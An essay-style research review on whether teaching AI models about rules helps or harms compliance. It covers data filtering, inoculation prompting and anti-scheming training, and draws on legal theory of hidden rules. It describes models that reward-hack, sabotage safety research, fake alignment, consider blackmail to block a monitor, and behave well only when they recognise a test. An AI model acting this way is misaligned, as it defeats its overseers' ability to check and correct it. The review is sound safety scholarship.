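The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and only the good ones affected scenarios that the documents did not cover. Many of the good examples describe an AI system that considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects it. The model trained on them learned a good deal about breaches, yet it did far better than a model trained on text from which the team had removed most discussion of AI (31% on the first set of scenarios). This is the clearest evidence that teaching a model about a boundary can make it less inclined to cross it, although choices between two written options are a weak guide to conduct, as Ozer and Nti found with their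 written dilemmas.

The advantage persisted after all the models had received the same training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model first trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one first trained on ordinary text. The model first trained on bad examples also ended up better than the one first trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. However, when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

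*consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers from Hu and colleagues' study that publishing descriptions of how AI could go wrong may make AI more likely to go wrong in those ways. This inference is too broad, because a description of reward hacking reduced reward hacking when it also portrayed Claude as refusing to do it. The concern is more reasonable for scenarios in which the AI carries out the harmful plan, but Tice and colleagues found only a modest effect from such stories.

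Neither study varied how precisely the text described the boundary while keeping the characters' behaviour the same. A researcher could separate the two effects by writing four sets of documents that describe a rule either vaguely or in exact detail and show AI systems either keeping it or breaking it. If models given only the documents about obedient systems broke the rule more often when it was described in exact detail, the information itself would be the cause.

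### The same cheating under a different description

The strongest evidence about what a breach implies comes from models that cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for solving programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the training instructions described reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misconduct.

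Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. The instructions always contained hints about how to cheat. In some runs, they also told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They then looked for misconduct elsewhere, for example by giving the model a chance to blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitor, or to frame a colleague for breaking securities law. Models that had learned to cheat without the additional instructions became more misaligned, while those that had learned to cheat with them scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

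Both groups knew the same tricks, so knowing how to cheat cannot explain the difference. The added sentences changed the meaning of the act by moving the boundary, so that the instructions allowed a model to exploit a faulty test. A model without those sentences was practising breaches, and it apparently became more like an agent that commits them. Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect of practice in another open model, gpt-oss-120b. Training it to cheat on tests increased its shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

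A model that didn't know exploiting a test was wrong would presumably learn nothing bad about itself by doing it. If so, knowing the rule does no harm to a model that follows it, but makes things worse when careless trainers reward the model for breaking it. The experiments don't test this directly, because nobody compared models that differed only in whether they recognised the cheating as forbidden.

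Golechha and colleagues at AISI found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge. Jose and Stastny's own result comes from one model, with five training runs per condition.

Developers might prefer to teach the harmless interpretation in advance, in case a model later learns to cheat without their noticing. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed convinced. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after it had learned to cheat, it scored as more misaligned than cheating models that had never read the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

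A second set of documents had the intended effect. These linked reward hacking to a preference for consequentialist answers to ethical questions (answers that judge an act by its results). Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone, but a model that read the documents and then learned to cheat gave many more such answers. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, such as the link between cheating and general bad character that a model picks up from human writing. They concede that two hundred million tokens (roughly, word fragments) is very little compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions in a model's original training, and that a larger or more specific collection might have worked.

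*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports mixed results from other attempts to shape a model's character with documents. In one, documents about a model's constitution (its developers' statement of how they want it to behave) improved its conduct in unfamiliar situations, and the improvement could survive later training with rewards. In another, by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, the benefits tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length, and they were never clear in realistic tests.

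## When ignorance would be safer

Text about a rule can make a language model more or less likely to break it, so a cautious developer might prefer to keep the rule from the model. A model that does not know the rule cannot break it deliberately, but it can still break it by accident. Whether ignorance is safer therefore depends on how often each kind of breach happens and how much harm it does.

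### Accidents against deliberate breaches

Suppose one delivery planner cannot see the nine-hour limit and picks routes at random, so it sends out an overlong route on 4% of mornings. Another planner has the table and breaches the limit by accident on 0.2% of mornings, when unexpected traffic holds the driver up. If every breach does the same harm, ignorance is safer only when the informed planner also breaches the limit deliberately on more than 3.8% of mornings, or about one in 26.

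A deliberate breach may be worse than an accident, because the agent can pick the most harmful of the forbidden actions or wait until nobody is checking. If it does k times as much harm, ignorance is safer when

km + 0.2% > 4%, that is, when m > 3.8%/k.

For k = 100, the threshold is 0.038%, or about one morning in 2,600. One overlong route is unlikely to be a hundred times worse than another, but that ratio is plausible in other jobs. A pharmacist who misreads a prescription usually harms one patient, while one who sets out to poison people could harm a great many.

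The model's least realistic assumption is that the ignorant planner picks routes at random. In the June figures, deliveries peak at twelve hours, so an ignorant planner that instead picks the route delivering the most parcels will send out an overlong route every morning. Ignorance is then safer only if the informed planner is very badly behaved or its deliberate breaches are very harmful.

| Harm of a deliberate breach compared with an accident | Threshold for m if the ignorant planner picks at random | Threshold for m if it picks the route with the most parcels |
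|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.8% | 99.8% |
| 10 times | 0.38% | 10% |
| 100 times | 0.038% | 1% |

Ignorance is safest when an agent's ordinary goal does not lead it towards the boundary, which is also when people least need a rule. An ignorant planner that used only approved routes would never cross the boundary, but whoever approved the routes would have to know where it lies.

The model also treats breaches as independent. If the company runs copies of one planner in 500 towns, their accidents will happen on different days, but if one copy has a motive to breach, the others probably have it too. The model also holds m fixed, although an agent that learns may change both what it knows and what it wants.

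### Leaving things out of the training text

Developers of language models have long removed text from training data that they don't want a model to imitate. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this practice by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. For some models, they used a program to score how likely each passage was to be profane, insulting or threatening, and removed everything above a chosen score. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. The models that recognised it best were trained on text with the *least* toxic passages removed.

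Longpre and colleagues gave every model further training on labelled examples before testing how well it recognised toxicity, but this training did not close the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The filtered models also did slightly worse on questions unrelated to toxicity. Having less text to learn from may explain some of this, but probably not all of it, because when a different filter removed more than half of the text for low quality, the resulting models did slightly better than the unfiltered one.

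These models are tiny by current standards, and a developer today would correct a model's behaviour after its initial training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the trade-off in that case in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They then steered the finished models away from toxicity by shifting their activations, much as researchers do with persona vectors. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how badly they predicted ordinary web text, a rough measure of lost general ability.

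| Steering | Toxicity, clean text only | Prediction error | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so steering it away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. The benefit was largest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and smaller beyond that. It also depended on the kind of correction. When the researchers trained the models on examples of good answers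 instead of steering them, the 4chan text lowered the toxicity score only from 39.3 to 37.6.

These results assume that whoever corrects the model wants it to be polite. Someone who obtained the unsteered 4chan model would have the more toxic of the two models, and could presumably steer it towards toxicity just as easily, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to build models that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons. They discarded about 8% of the training documents, each of which contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then tested the models with fairly harmless questions on neighbouring topics. On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no loss of ability in unrelated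 subjects.

This ignorance was hard to undo. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, whereas defences added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such defence, circuit breaking, disrupts the way a model processes harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models none of the missing biology, so the circuit-broken models had apparently kept the knowledge and lost only the ability to use it.

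The filtered models could still answer questions correctly when each one came with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Circuit breaking protected against this, so it complements filtering, but no model withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models on false biology, but this often raised their scores instead of lowering them. They suspect that even false text on the subject helped the models guess the answers.

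### Not knowing a subject and not knowing a rule

A model could know nothing about viruses and still know that it must not help anyone build a biological weapon. Another could know virology thoroughly without knowing which questions to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues produced something closer to the first kind of model, while a developer who worries about teaching boundaries is proposing the second.

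The two kinds of ignorance affect different premises of the dual-use argument. An agent that does not know the subject fails the condition in premise 3, that it can perform the action. An agent that does not know the boundary lacks the information in premise 2, that the action would be a breach, but it is no less able to perform the action. A pharmacist who knows every drug but has never heard of controlled substances is therefore unsafe, because she will probably break the rules on them often without knowing it.

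O'Brien and colleagues tentatively explain why filtering worked for biology but has worked less well for toxicity. Facts about a particular virus are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can find most of them. Being rude requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick up the tendency from almost anywhere. Li and colleagues' work rests on the idea that a model sometimes has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this idea applies to tendencies such as rudeness, not to scientific facts.

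Whether a filter could remove knowledge of a rule's boundary depends on the rule. It could easily remove a precise figure such as the nine-hour limit. But a model learns the boundary of a rule against deceiving people from countless stories, arguments and apologies, much as it learns what an insult is. For rules like that, the toxicity studies are a better guide than the biology study, and they suggest that a model kept from examples of breaches would be worse at recognising breaches. None of the three studies tested this directly, because none removed a rule from the training data while keeping the material on its subject.

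Removing the subject is also often impossible. To keep the planner from working out which routes are too long, the company would have to hide the driving times, which the planner needs to schedule anything.

### Teaching the text of the rule

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried the opposite approach. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a short written set of principles before acting. The principles forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed considerably from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

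This training taught the models in some detail what counts as a covert action, so it should have backfired if knowing the boundary were dangerous in itself. It also rewarded them for obeying, so the improvement doesn't show what the knowledge alone would have done. But developers can always reward obedience to a rule when they teach it. A rate of 0.4% would be well under the planner's threshold of 3.8% and about ten times its threshold of 0.038%, though the comparison is rough because the researchers designed the evaluations to tempt the models.

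After the training, however, the models more often wrote in their reasoning that somebody was testing them. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that a lack of it increased them, so they could not rule out that part of the fall in covert actions came from models recognising the tests. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test has learned both what the rule forbids and when people are checking, but it needs only the first to obey.

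### A rule for citizens and a rule for judges

A legal system could try to keep those two kinds of information apart. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, starts from Jeremy Bentham's observation that a law against stealing and a law telling judges to hang thieves are two laws, addressed to different people. Dan-Cohen calls the first a conduct rule and the second a decision rule. He imagines a society in which the public and the officials occupy soundproof rooms, and each group hears only the rules meant for it. He calls this acoustic separation.

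Dan-Cohen's main example is duress. Suppose someone helps with a robbery because the robbers have threatened to kill her. It seems unfair to punish her for giving in to a threat that the judge might not have resisted either. But if everybody knew that threats excuse crimes, some people would give in too readily. Acoustic separation would avoid both problems, because the public would hear only that robbery is forbidden, while judges would hear that they should not punish people who took part under duress. Dan-Cohen thinks real legal systems work a little like this, because officials pay attention to rules that most citizens never hear about. He offers this as an interpretation and says he is not endorsing it.

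The citizens in this story have been given a stricter version of the boundary than the one judges apply, rather than being kept ignorant of it. The delivery company could do the same by telling the planner that the limit is eight and a half hours and telling the dispatcher to cancel only routes longer than nine hours.

Singer (1986), in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, replies that the decision rules would not stay secret. Jurors hear them and then return to the public, newspapers report the verdicts, and officials are members of the public too. Habitual offenders would learn the real rules soonest, since they see them applied whenever they are prosecuted, and would pass them on in prison. The people it is most important to deter would then know the lenient rule best.

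Officials may not even want to keep the secret. Singer describes the 1884 trial of Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a companion. The court declared emphatically that necessity does not excuse murder. But the newspapers had predicted mercy, the judges did not wear the black caps customary for a death sentence, and the Crown spared both men.

Courts could deal with leaks by denying the excuse to anyone who relied on it, and Dan-Cohen suggests some already do. Singer objects that reliance is almost impossible to prove, so courts would deny the excuse to anyone who knew about it. A professor of criminal law who raised a student's grade under threat of death could lose the excuse because she taught it. Singer also doubts that people in such emergencies think about legal defences at all. If he is right about that, publishing the excuse would do little harm,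 and there would be little reason to hide it.

Singer's other objections would apply even if nothing leaked. A rule that overstates what it forbids makes people give up things they were entitled to do, and a government that misleads its citizens about the law is not governing by law. Dan-Cohen answers that nobody complains about escaping a punishment he expected. *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress* similarly holds that fair warning has little to do with excuses such as duress. But Singer points out that the victim may well complain, and so may people who gave something up to obey the strict version.

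Deceiving a delivery planner does not wrong it in the way that deceiving a citizen wrongs the citizen, so the argument from the rule of law has little force in the planner's case. Excessive caution is still a problem, and means about three fewer parcels delivered a day in June. Leaks are still a danger too, because a planner that discovers that nobody enforces the limit it was given has a reason to doubt the company's other limits.

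### How long ignorance lasts

Dan-Cohen concedes in a footnote that people might guess the hidden rules from the pattern of outcomes. An agent that learns from feedback does this routinely. Suppose the planner knows how long each route takes but not where the limit lies, and the company tells it after each route whether it committed a breach. If it always tries the middle route of the range that remains, it will locate the limit among 1,000 routes in ten mornings, with only two breaches. A planner that isn't looking for the limit will take longer, but if it picks routes at random for a year and records the results, it will on average be able to classify all but four or five of the 1,000.

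The company could hide the verdicts too, but then the planner would never learn to have fewer accidents. Any feedback that helps it avoid breaches also gives it some information about where they are.

Ignorance of a subject lasts longer than ignorance of a boundary, since a model cannot work out the details of a laboratory procedure from a few verdicts. O'Brien and colleagues are nevertheless cautious about their result. They say that 10,000 steps of training is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors. An agent that can search the web may also find the missing passage during an ordinary task.

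The agent's owners may not notice when it learns the rule, and they may have had no chance to see what it would do with that knowledge. This is the strongest practical reason for teaching the rule early, under supervision, while a breach would still do little harm.

### Checking for a motive

Those who rely on good motives have to show that m is small. A tester would need about 80 trials without a deliberate breach to be 95% confident that m is below 3.8%, and about 7,900 to be equally confident that it is below 0.038%. Running that many trials is feasible for software, but these figures assume that the agent behaves in the trials as it would elsewhere. The study by OpenAI and Apollo Research gives a reason to doubt this assumption. More trials of the same kind would not help, because a model that recognises one of them as a test will probably recognise the others too.

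It is easier to check that an agent lacks knowledge than that it lacks a motive, because a tester can try to force the knowledge out. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers regard resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a model really lacks a dangerous ability. A developer could use this evidence to argue that a model is safe whatever its motives. No test for a missing motive is as direct. If a tester trained a model to misbehave and it did, the result would reveal little about its motives before the training.

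The evidence is still imperfect. The circuit-broken models also looked ignorant until they were trained on Wikipedia, so a tester who only asks questions could mistake suppressed knowledge for missing knowledge. Even a determined attack shows only the minimum an attacker could recover, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own, because someone may later devise a better one.

### When an outsider supplies the motive

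Under duress, the motive for breaking a rule comes from outside the person. An honest bank clerk may still open the safe for a robber who threatens her child. Some banks therefore fit time locks and put up a sign saying that the staff cannot open the safe. The clerk's inability to open it protects the money, and also protects her if the robber believes the sign. She still knows that emptying the safe is forbidden, and the bank has no reason to hide that from her.

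The reply that knowledge is harmless without motive is weakest when a developer publishes a model's parameters. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model, so m then depends on those people rather than on the model. If 10,000 people download it and each has a one in 10,000 chance of trying to misuse it, the chance that at least one of them will try is 63%. Removing a dangerous subject from the model's knowledge then helps a lot, provided outsiders cannot easily put it back. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to doing so would be getting good training data. The materials they used to attack and test their models had cost over $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Someone who can already find the right passage to show the model may not need the model much.

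For models that a company runs on its own computers, the researchers suggest keeping the dangerous subject in a separate database that the model can access only when working for trusted users. This takes advantage of the weakness they found, which is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. A vaccine researcher could then use knowledge that a stranger cannot reach.

Hiding the boundary gives no such protection. Outsiders usually know what is forbidden, often because the rule is public, and a model has to recognise a forbidden request before it can refuse it. A planner with no information about the nine-hour limit will not object when a hacker asks it for a fourteen-hour route. O'Brien and colleagues report that models trained on text filtered for toxic and generally harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. Li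 and colleagues attacked their steered models with specially constructed prompts and succeeded 46% of the time against the model trained on clean data, but 38.5% of the time against the one whose training data included 4chan. On 200 prompts, that difference could be due to chance.
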